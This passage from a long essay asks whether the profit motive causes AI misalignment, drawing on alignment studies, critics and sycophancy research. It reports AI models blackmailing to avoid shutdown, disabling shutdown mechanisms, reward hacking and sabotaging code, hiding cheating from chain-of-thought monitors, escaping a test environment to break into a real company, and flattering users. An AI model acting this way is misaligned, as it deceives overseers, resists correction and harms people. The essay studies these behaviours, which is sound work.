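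Benefit in the model also depends only on the wishes of whoever gives the instructions. If an owner cared nothing for the community's well-being, its collapse would not count as a loss to him, and his recommender would count as a success. So the theorems are about failures of direct alignment, whether the owner is selfish or kind.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to avoid the loss. The system could leave every omitted feature as it was, although this is hard to arrange without a complete list of those features. Or the operator could keep revising the objective. For example, when the website has only two slots of entertainment, a little more entertainment is worth about twice as much as a little more news, so the operator tells the system to add some. At five slots she stops it. This works if the system wastes nothing, changes the page slowly enough for her to react, and does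 not interfere with her ability to give it new instructions.

That is fairly reassuring for today's weaker systems, because engineers revise objectives all the time, but a superintelligence of the kind MIRI fears would stop them. The model also assumes the robot faithfully pursues whatever objective it is given, so it leaves out inner alignment, which MIRI considers the harder part.

### What researchers have observed

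Much of the evidence about misaligned behaviour comes from tests designed to provoke it. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for misbehaviour by models that act on their own rather than just answer questions. In the best-known scenario, a model handling email for an invented company reads emails showing that the person who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Models from many developers sometimes resorted to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs.

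*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later looked for the cause and concluded that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, in which the model had no tools to act with. When the model had to act alone in a dramatic story, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from the text in its earlier training, which probably included a good deal of science fiction. In one scenario, a Claude model misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude.

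Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training the model to give good advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best of this direct training and needed only a twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

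These results are better than MIRI's argument predicts. If training changed models only superficially, training a model on advice about other people's dilemmas should not have changed what it did when it faced one itself. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But a perfect score may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic also admits that its checks cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

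An ownership critic might ask why Anthropic released models that could act on their own before its safety training covered that kind of work. Competition may have been a factor, though Kutasov and colleagues do not discuss the question. The rest of their explanation would apply to any developer. A public laboratory that trained a model on the same novels and websites would give it the same ideas about how AIs behave.

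*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) examines how misbehaviour might grow out of ordinary training, a less contrived case than blackmail in an invented office. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program quit early so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing such tricks and then trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked.

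As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to pretend to be aligned and to cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to help with their project's code, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked much better. The model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared, perhaps because it no longer associated cheating with being a bad AI. The tasks came from Anthropic's real training, but the researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat on them.

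Attempts to discourage cheating can also teach a model to hide it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On programming tasks, the model often wrote that it planned to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading the reasoning. The researchers then penalised the first model during training whenever its reasoning revealed such a plan. After enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer mentioned the plan, which made its reasoning a worse guide to what it was doing. The researchers therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

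None of these cases harmed anyone outside the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an earlier test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, so o1 found an open port and started the server itself, but all of this took place inside the test. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was also taking a cybersecurity test, but it got out of the test and harmed a real company.

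In its account of the blackmail work, Anthropic says that models are not yet capable enough for failures like these to pose catastrophic risks. It also says that fully aligning highly intelligent models is an unsolved problem, and that it does not know whether its training methods will keep working as models improve. If people are safe today partly because models are limited, that protection will weaken as models become more capable.

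### Whether misalignment needs a commercial owner

All the models in these studies came from private companies, so the results can't show whether a different kind of owner would have avoided the problem. These include DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and which used blackmail in 79 per cent of runs in Anthropic's original blackmail test. Publishing a model's weights lets other people run and alter it, but only after the developer has trained it.

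University research offers a cleaner but much simpler case. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects stories from researchers whose programs succeeded in unwelcome ways. University computer scientists built one of these programs, GenProg, to repair faulty software automatically. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research centre, evaluated it on a broken sorting program and scored each attempted repair by whether the items in the resulting list were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which got full marks because an empty list has no items out of order.

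No investor was pressing the laboratory's researchers for returns, and they had no reason to want an empty list. Their score didn't measure what they wanted, which was the same mistake Ted made. So misalignment can occur without a commercial owner. The case doesn't show whether commercial owners make misalignment more common, and GenProg was far too simple to resist correction.

A better test would run the same scenarios on a company's model and an equally capable one from a public laboratory. This is hard to do because companies have built nearly all of the most capable models. For now, the evidence supports the claim that present training methods can produce misaligned behaviour whoever uses them, which is narrower than MIRI's claim.

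### The sceptics' objections

Many sceptics accept that AI systems misbehave but doubt that this gives any reason to expect extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), looking for unstated assumptions. Many papers treated progress in games and benchmarks as progress towards general intelligence. A considerable number assumed that AI would become conscious or sentient without explaining how. Others attached precise probabilities to events that nobody knows how to predict, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesses look authoritative.

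Bareis and colleagues also found that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, data centres and the power of large technology companies. They think this omission makes the technology seem to advance by itself. Leggett's paper, one of the few exceptions, compares runaway AI to a capitalist economy driven by returns, much as Chiang did. Bareis and colleagues conclude that policymakers should pay more attention to who controls AI now and less to the worst it might one day do.

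Some of these criticisms don't apply to the argument in this section. Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on AI being conscious, just as Stockfish doesn't have to be conscious to win at chess. Bareis and colleagues also suspect technology companies of promoting the idea of runaway AI to raise their own value. That can't be MIRI's motive, since it wants governments to stop the companies from building their most ambitious product. The review covers only papers found in two databases of academic journals in September 2024, so it leaves out the 2025 book, the experiments of the past two years, and most of the blogs and reports in which this debate has taken place.

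*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table, which is not from Carlsmith, shows where an owner could make a difference.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Where the owner comes in |
|---|---|---|
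| People can afford to build AI systems that plan and act with great skill | 65% | Investment affects the date |
| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Profit is one incentive and military power another |
| Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | The owner decides what to release |
| Some of the unsafe systems will seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | A careful owner might limit their access |
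| This will go on until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Hardly at all |
| That loss would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Not at all |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10 per cent. Bareis and colleagues' complaint about false precision could apply to these numbers. But the assumptions are explicit, so a reader who disagrees with one can work out how much it affects the total. Giving the third premise only a 10 per cent chance of being true, for example, would lower the total to about 1.3 per cent. An ownership critic who expected socially owned laboratories to have half as strong a reason to build such systems might halve the probability of the second premise, lowering the total to about 2.6 per cent. Ownership can therefore have a large effect on whether anyone builds a dangerous system, even if it has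 very little effect on what the system does afterwards.

The neglect of chips and data centres is a more serious criticism of predictions about when superintelligence will arrive. Bareis and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that limits on hardware and research productivity would constrain runaway improvement. If he is right, people will have longer to prepare, but a slower arrival would not by itself make a superintelligence easier to align.

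Reviewers have criticized the book more for its certainty than for hidden assumptions. The reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers its central thesis unproven and thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that the book does not fully explain some of its premises.

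The doubt about alignment is the most important, because MIRI's confidence depends on the claim that almost any mismatch between a system's goals and ours would be fatal. Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes that claim. He points out that image-recognition systems classify pictures in ways no human would, and make mistakes no human would, yet are reliable enough for practical use. An AI with strange motives might likewise be safe enough. He still thinks relying on this would be extremely dangerous with systems smarter than people, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm that anyone might have to try.

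Sceptics also have a point about vague terms. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) agree that people who warn about losing control seldom explain what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, AI far weaker than a superintelligence can cause people to lose control without gaining control of anything itself. If a town's hospitals came to depend on a scheduling system that kept failing, residents would lose some control over their health care even though the system had no plans of its own.

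Chin and colleagues add that control is relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it. Who owns the system matters much more in these cases than in MIRI's. A company might be satisfied with a scheduling system that cut its costs, while the patients had no way to change it.

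## The view that the profit motive produces misaligned AI

Some critics of the AI companies worry about both capitalist ownership and misaligned systems, and think the pursuit of profit is one reason people may lose control of AI. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that combines the two concerns. According to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, it would ban superintelligence to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

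That phrase doesn't explain why oligarchs would be more likely than anyone else to build such machines. Some economists argue that an AI system takes on the goal of the economy that produces it. The journalist Garrison Lovely and the British socialist group Workers Power argue that companies racing for profit won't spend long enough on safety. Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, argues that commercial choices are already part of the design of today's models. These claims need separate evidence, and not all of them are about failures of direct alignment.

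### Whether AI learns its goals from the economy

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) approach AI from post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They argue that the present economy aims at endless growth and serves people and the environment badly. Humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, which mark the limits of a safe environment, while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. They reason that if the economy doesn't serve human wellbeing, we can hardly expect the AI it produces to do so.

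They make a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. If we developed it in an economy devoted to growth, they write, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". A superintelligence with that goal might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

O'Neill and colleagues assume that a model acquires the goal of the economy around it, but they cite no experiment in which this happened. Training improves a model on a particular measure, such as how well it predicts the next word or whether its code passes a test, and GDP is not one of those measures. A company's owner may want it to grow every year without its model having that goal.

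The profit motive could shape an AI's behavior in at least two ways. A company could tell its AI to increase profits. If the AI harmed other people in doing so, it would still be doing what its operator wanted, as Mark's recommender did, so the failure would be one of social alignment. A company could also train a system on a proxy objective that tends to bring in money, such as time spent in an app. If the system pursued that objective further than even the company wanted, that would be misalignment with a commercial origin. But other kinds of owners would also have to use proxies, and theirs would leave out different things.

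A model might also learn to favor growth from its training text, much as Anthropic's researchers think Claude learned ideas about how AIs behave from stories. It's hard to predict whether the text would make a model favor growth or oppose it, because the internet contains plenty of both enthusiasm and criticism. A laboratory in a post-growth country would probably train its models on much the same text.

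MIRI's argument is another difficulty for this view. If more money and computing power would help a capable system achieve nearly any goal, it might seek both even in a society where nobody cared about growth.

O'Neill and colleagues' main remedy is satisficing, meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one to an extreme. They would have AI aim for the "Doughnut", the economist Kate Raworth's picture of a good economy as a ring. The ring's inner edge marks the least people need, and its outer edge marks the most the planet can bear. They find it harder to imagine a disaster from an AI that tries to bring everyone into the ring than from one that tries to maximise GDP.

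The website with ten front-page slots shows why satisficing might help. Maximising entertainment left readers with far less than the maximum possible benefit of 4.47. Suppose the operator instead asks for at least four slots each of entertainment and news. The program can then choose four, five or six entertainment slots, and the benefit is never below √4 + √6, or about 4.45. That is close to the maximum, and she didn't need to know the ideal split to get it.

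The operator's thresholds protect only what she thought to include. If readers also valued local announcements and she forgot them, the program could drop them, although it would have less reason to do so than a program designed to fill every slot with entertainment. A very capable system might also take extreme steps to keep the thresholds met, such as locking her out of the website so that she couldn't change the page. Satisficing therefore makes a slightly wrong goal less dangerous, but developers would still need a way to give the system the goal they chose.

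O'Neill and colleagues also want caps on resources, such as limits on computing power or on the energy that data centres use. They argue that better technology alone may not reduce the use of energy and materials because of the rebound effect, in which the owner of a factory that becomes more efficient usually uses the savings to make more goods. High taxes would be another way to discourage wasteful uses of AI. Limits on computing power could also slow the development of dangerous systems, and they would restrict public laboratories as much as private ones.

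They propose treating AI as a global commons, a shared resource that many overlapping public bodies govern together. They suggest turning the leading laboratories into non-profits under collective ownership. But because AI affects everyone, not only the laboratories' workers, they also see a strong argument for nationalising its development or handing it to an international institution modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva.

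The proposal most directly relevant to loss of control is to favour tools over agents. A tool helps a person with a specific problem, as AlphaFold does by predicting protein structures, while an agent makes decisions and acts on them. O'Neill and colleagues cite a plan by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. Much of MIRI's argument might not apply to such a system, because the argument depends on AI that pursues goals over long periods.

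The economy matters here because companies build agents partly to sell them. This is a better link between profit and loss of control than the one O'Neill and colleagues put first, because it requires only that companies choose which machines to build, not that the machines absorb anyone's economic beliefs. However, the link isn't exclusive to companies, since ministries and armies might want agents too.

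O'Neill and colleagues also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. Hinton expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, which would cause mass unemployment and raise profits. "That's not AI's fault," he added, "that is the capitalist system."

Hinton has also often warned about losing control of AI since he left Google in 2023, but his remark about capitalism is about jobs. A machine that replaces a clerk on her employer's instructions does what the employer wants. So Hinton believes both dangers are real, but this remark gives no reason to think that capitalism causes misalignment.

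### Companies that won't take the time

Lovely set out his view in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a long 2024 essay in Jacobin, and developed it in his 2026 book *Obsolete*. He takes the possibility of human extinction seriously, which is unusual for a writer in a socialist magazine. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, which excerpts the essay, he recalls left-wing friends telling him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He agreed that the two were alike but found this "not exactly reassuring". Chiang had made the same comparison to dismiss the danger from machines.

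The essay also explains how profit could make a dangerous system harder to switch off. Lovely argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging it, as people often suggest, might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. On this account, the system wouldn't need to defend itself, at least at first, because its owners and customers would defend it.

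Lovely's main argument is about how much alignment work companies do. *"Sam Altman Would Hate It." My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (2026) describes an "Alignment Polycrisis" with four layers. The technical layer is getting machines to do what you want, and the normative layer is wanting the right things. The economic layer is that unregulated competitors will do as much alignment work as helps them compete. The geopolitical layer is that fear of foreign rivals drives countries to race each other.

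This view does not imply that companies will neglect alignment altogether, because customers want assistants that follow instructions. But companies might stop when further work would cost them more than it brings in. Suppose each month of alignment work costs a company £10 million in sales lost to rivals. The first month removes faults that annoy customers and is worth £30 million to the company. The second is worth £12 million. The third would make a rare disaster less likely, which is worth £200 million to the public but only £2 million to the company. The company therefore releases the product after two months' work.

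If the company had no rivals, a month's delay might cost it only £1 million, and it would do the third month as well. A law that made it pay for disasters or a public owner who cared about the full £200 million could have the same effect. The company in the example skips the third month because it has rivals and doesn't bear most of the cost of a disaster, and changing the owner is only one of several ways to fix that. Public ownership might not work, because a government that feared falling behind another country could consider a month's delay far worse than losing £10 million.

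If Lovely is right, commercial models should behave best where customers can easily see what they do. Anthropic's chat-based safety training, which left its models less reliable when they acted on their own, fits this prediction quite well. But developers with no profit motive could have made the same mistake, because most people were using the models to chat. Showing that competition has led companies to cut safety work would require separate evidence about their decisions.

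The argument also depends on how difficult alignment is. If aligning a system took an extra month, most companies would probably do it. If it took two years, a company with rivals close behind might well skip it, while a patient owner could wait. If nobody could do it by present methods, as MIRI believes, the patient owner would fail too, though later. The profit motive therefore matters most if alignment is possible but slow. Lovely's view has an advantage over MIRI's because it gives a reason to worry even if alignment is fairly tractable.

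Lovely calls people who share his position AI reformers. Christopher Webb's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026), quotes Lovely's claim that AI's present harms and possible catastrophes are "symptoms of the same underlying dynamics", by which he means competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. His examples of present harms include chatbots that have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves.

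Two harms can share a cause and still need different remedies. If a company released a chatbot too early, a few more months of testing might have revealed how it talks to unhappy teenagers, but the same delay might reveal nothing about a superintelligence clever enough to behave well during tests. Lovely seems to recognise this, since he says that solving the alignment problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with machines that replace people. In *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, he writes that the default path leads to "dystopia or doom", depending on whether the machines obey. Obedient machines would bring dystopia by making their owners enormously powerful and everyone else unnecessary.

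Workers Power reaches a similar diagnosis in *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Workers Power finds their case compelling and repeats much of it. It cites a safety report in which OpenAI's o3 model disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. It says that successful alignment is impossible while capitalists and the profit motive have a monopoly on AI, because companies must release new models quickly to keep investors interested.

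The review wrongly attributes this view to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think alignment by present methods would fail no matter who attempted it. The o3 result doesn't support the review's version either. It shows that a company's model resisted shutdown, but not that the company's haste caused it to.

Workers Power does suggest why a different owner might succeed. It says that alignment might be possible if developers crafted models instead of growing them. A company that had to release something every few months would have little time to look for a way to do this, and a public laboratory with more time might look harder. But universities grow their models too, because nobody knows how to write such a capable system by hand, and Workers Power doesn't explain how its socialist engineers would do it.

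Lovely and Workers Power disagree most about what should happen next. Lovely considered milder proposals that would make him look less naive, but decided that the only adequate answer was to stop. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, he argues that nobody should even pursue machines that can replace all human labour unless there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that they are safe. He also supports Irreplaceable, a campaign for democratic control over AI that called a national walkout for October 2026 to demand a freeze on the technology.

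Workers Power rejects the international treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which would put powerful computing equipment in monitored locations and allow attacks on the data centres of countries that refused to join. It calls the treaty utopian and dangerous, and points out that governments are in an arms race. It wants a workers' movement to expropriate the AI companies' laboratories and data centres without compensation and put them under the control of workers and users. It argues that a socialist society could then use AI safely, and that AI would make economic planning much more powerful.

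Under Lovely's conditions, a workers' council would have to wait for the same scientific consensus as a company. Under Workers Power's plan, development could continue once the right people were in charge, but they couldn't interpret the models' weights either. Unless they also stopped to solve that problem, expropriation would remove one reason for haste but leave the technical danger largely unchanged. Lovely reports in *Obsolete is a Financial Times Best Economics Book of 2026!* that the newspaper's reviewer thought the impact of AGI would be existential even under some sort of social control.

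### What a new owner would inherit

Morozov is more interested in what companies have built than in how quickly they work. In *Socialism After AI*, a 2025 essay in The Ideas Letter, he argues that socialists usually treat technology as a neutral set of tools that capitalists use badly and socialists would use better. But he says designers always have alternatives. He cites the historian David Noble, who found that when there were several ways to automate a factory, owners repeatedly chose the one that moved knowledge from the shop floor to management, even when it was less efficient.

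Morozov thinks the same has happened with AI. Companies trained their language models on text they could collect cheaply, adjusted them to sound fluent and plausible, and charged for each use. They gave the models a conversational interface, which he considers a product decision meant to encourage certain kinds of use and attachment. Even the usual idea of AI, as a huge general-purpose model in a distant data centre whose workings are secret, reflects what suited those companies.

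If a government nationalised such a company, some of the commercial choices would disappear quickly, while others would last for years. The government could stop charging for each use and publish the weights within a day, and it could replace the chat window within a few weeks. But it would need to retrain the model to change what the model had learned from all that text, and it might find that the company's engineers knew how to build only one kind of AI.

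Morozov's argument is mostly about systems that work as their makers intended. An assistant that encourages people to become attached to it isn't misaligned if its maker wanted that. But misalignment depends on what the operator wants, so a change of ownership can make the same system misaligned. If a public broadcaster took over Mark's recommender in order to inform people, the software would still maximise engagement, which the broadcaster never intended. Anyone who thinks a transfer of ownership is enough has to explain how the new owner would find and change all the goals the system kept from the old owner.

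It's harder to show that a different owner would have made different choices. A public laboratory might also have built enormous models, because they tend to be more capable, and chosen a chat window, because people find it easy to use. Morozov later admitted that the only AI we know so far is the capitalist kind. His claim about commercial origins is therefore as hard to test as the claim that misalignment would occur under any owner.

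Morozov proposes instead that many groups try different kinds of AI. A city might run open models trained on public documents and use them in schools and clinics under rules that residents set. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. He thinks people would find out what they value by using such systems, because AI changes the abilities and desires of the people who are supposed to judge it.

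In the essay, Morozov also attacks the plans of Aaron Benanav, a scholar of economic development at Cornell University. Benanav wants to keep markets and competing firms but take investment out of private hands. Firms would pay their costs in points that nobody could turn into personal income or save for future investment. Elected boards of workers, consumers, experts and others would decide which large projects to fund, weighing ecology, care and free time as well as efficiency. Morozov imagines such a board ordering that AI be fair, private and good for wellbeing. He thinks the result would still feel as if someone had designed it without consulting us.

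In The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Benanav denies that he treats technology as neutral. He agrees that it reshapes how people live and what they want, but says the same is true of railways, electricity and having a child. His main objection is that Morozov ignores scarcity. In Benanav's economy, a school could experiment freely with existing AI tools. But if it wanted a new system for the whole district that took 20 to 30 million points from the year's education budget of 100 million, other projects would lose out. Benanav complains that Morozov never says who would choose between them.

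Benanav also wrote that companies had repeatedly announced AI agents without delivering them. That remark is now out of date, but his argument about scarcity doesn't depend on it. If anything, useful agents make the choice harder, because more people will want the same chips and electricity.

In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replies that his complaint was about alienation, the feeling that values mean little when a distant committee has chosen them. He was not worried that the boards would slow innovation, and he did not oppose collective decisions, since he had asked for institutions that could support experiments "at scale, with real resources". He adds that Benanav has kept the firm and the idea of efficiency, both of which he thinks carry capitalism into the new system. A care home in Benanav's economy would still have to stay within its budget or risk receivership, and it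 would have to justify an hour of a nurse's company as a cost, however highly the boards valued care.

Morozov partly accepts the criticism that he offers no blueprint. He says that Benanav wanted one and got "a mood board", and that designing institutions matters less than explaining why anyone would fight for them. That may be good political advice, but it doesn't help a city choose when it can afford only one of its AI projects. Benanav has the stronger argument about money, but it doesn't refute Morozov's point about inheritance. Benanav largely agrees with that point, since he too thinks that technologies change the people who adopt them. Both therefore reject the idea that socialists could take over the AI companies and keep running them the same way, only with better intentions.

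Both essayists run into a problem that alignment researchers would recognise, though neither discusses loss of control. A board that orders AI to be fair, private and good for wellbeing has to find proxy objectives for all three. Benanav answers that people would keep arguing about the measures and could petition to change them. Regular revision can work in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but only if the system doesn't change things too fast for people to react. An elected board that met every few months could probably keep up with a school's teaching software, but it would have a much harder time with an agent that could do a year's work between meetings.

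## Which present harms come from the profit motive

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier try to sort AI's faults by their source. They call it a technological problem when an AI system mixes up facts or falls for a stupid trick, and a question of incentives under capitalism when a company takes publishers' revenue or leaves other people to pay for its electricity.

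Sanders and Schneier's main example is an AI assistant for a doctor. It could free her to spend more time with each patient, or the managers of her practice could give her five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. Sanders and Schneier think market incentives, not technology, determine which of these happens.

The assistant works equally well in both versions, so better engineering wouldn't save the four doctors' jobs. But a public clinic might also dismiss them if its budget fell sharply, even though nobody would profit from it. Wanting to save money is different from wanting to make a profit, and the difference matters for several of the cases below.

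A harm comes from misalignment if it would disappear once the system did exactly what its operator wanted. The profit motive is a necessary part of the cause if the harm would not occur under an operator with no interest in profit. A harm can depend on both misalignment and the profit motive, or on neither.

| Harm | If the system did exactly what its operator wanted | If the operator had no interest in profit |
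|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that flatter their users | The worst would go, but milder flattery might stay | Some would remain |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Would remain | Would probably remain in part |
| Low-paid data work | Would remain | Would remain in part |
| Data centres' use of energy and water | Would remain | Would remain, perhaps on a smaller scale |
| The Dutch childcare benefits scandal | Would mostly remain | Happened without it |
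| Australia's Robodebt scheme | Would remain | Happened without it |
| The strike on a school in Minab, Iran | Depends on what commanders wanted the software to do | Happened without it, although a company supplied the software |

### Flattery

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or give in to them without good reason. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who notice this behavior see it as a by-product of training, while others see it as a business decision to keep people using the product. The best-documented case supports both explanations.

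On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users lavishly, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models to score well on a weighted total of several measures, and that for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been keeping flattery in check.

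Changing how much accuracy and popularity count in training can push a model towards flattery, even if nobody tells it to flatter. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total and popularity for 20, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.

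Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update based on those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, New York Times journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users were more likely to come back every day to one version of ChatGPT than to the others being tested. How often users returned had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version kept conversations going too readily, but was overruled. Anthropic had already built a test for sycophancy in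 2022.

The update was a case of misalignment, because OpenAI did not want a model this flattering. Its published rules discouraged flattery, and its most vocal users hated the result. The profit motive helps explain why the fault reached the public, since the company gave more weight to figures that mattered to its business than to its own staff's judgement.

OpenAI's next step looks more like Mark's decision to leave his recommender running. It went back to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how many would have fallen ill anyway, but after April OpenAI at least knew that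 its default model flattered people.

A company can also select for flattery without training a model to retain users. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares testing a new version to a training step, because in both a change is kept only if it improves a score. In an A/B test, the score is how many users come back. If a company repeats this often enough, its models will get better at bringing people back, whatever the engineers intended. The selection is fairly crude, though, since OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, while a single training run involves a vast number of small adjustments.

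The most direct evidence of commercial pressure comes from OpenAI's handling of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The model was less flattering and safer for people in distress, but some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from its most attached customers. Only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, so this probably cost the company little.

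The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. Part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of them.

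Cheng and colleagues also asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right than those given a candid one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also trusted the flattering chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. The researchers conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce the flattery.

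*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives less reason for worry. In the study, 1,500 people made economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to share with a stranger. The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Yet people who consulted it ended up less committed to that inclination than people who decided alone, apparently because even a biased adviser mentions things they hadn't considered. Both results could be right, since choosing investments is very different from holding a grievance against a friend.

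Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies. All of them favoured the user's first inclination, but the bias hadn't grown significantly since 2024. When the researchers made their own chatbot more flattering, people found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. These findings count against the idea that competition leads to ever more flattery, but they don't show that people want candour. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Perhaps most people like some flattery but not too much, and a company that wanted to please them would keep it at about its present level. Conlon and Schwardmann consider their results consistent with this.

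All the models in that comparison came from companies. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) included some that did not, among them Apertus, built by Swiss public institutions, and OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Huang and Cai gave each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in the cookies he makes for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They supplied the model's first verdict, for instance that this was wrong. The user then either made a neutral remark or said he was fairly confident that the act was acceptable.

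When the user disagreed, a version of Apertus became 10 percentage points more likely to drop its verdict before its developers trained it on example conversations, and 27 points more likely afterwards. For the finished model, the increase was 30 points. For a version of OLMo, the increase went from 24 to 59 points soon after its developers added instructions and answers to its training text.

So models can learn to give way to users even without a commercial owner. Huang and Cai measured whether models give way, not whether they flatter users, and public developers' models may have picked up some of the habit from text written by commercial chatbots. They also found that most of the models already gave way before the final stages of training, where developers do most to shape a chatbot's manner. Those stages sometimes increased the tendency and sometimes reduced it. A public developer would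 face much the same tendency as a company, but would have less reason to leave it in place because users enjoyed it.

### Jobs for young workers

An employer who replaces a junior analyst with AI gets what he wanted, so solving direct alignment wouldn't bring the job back. It might lead to more job losses, because employers can hand more work to software they trust. It's hard to establish how many jobs AI has eliminated so far.

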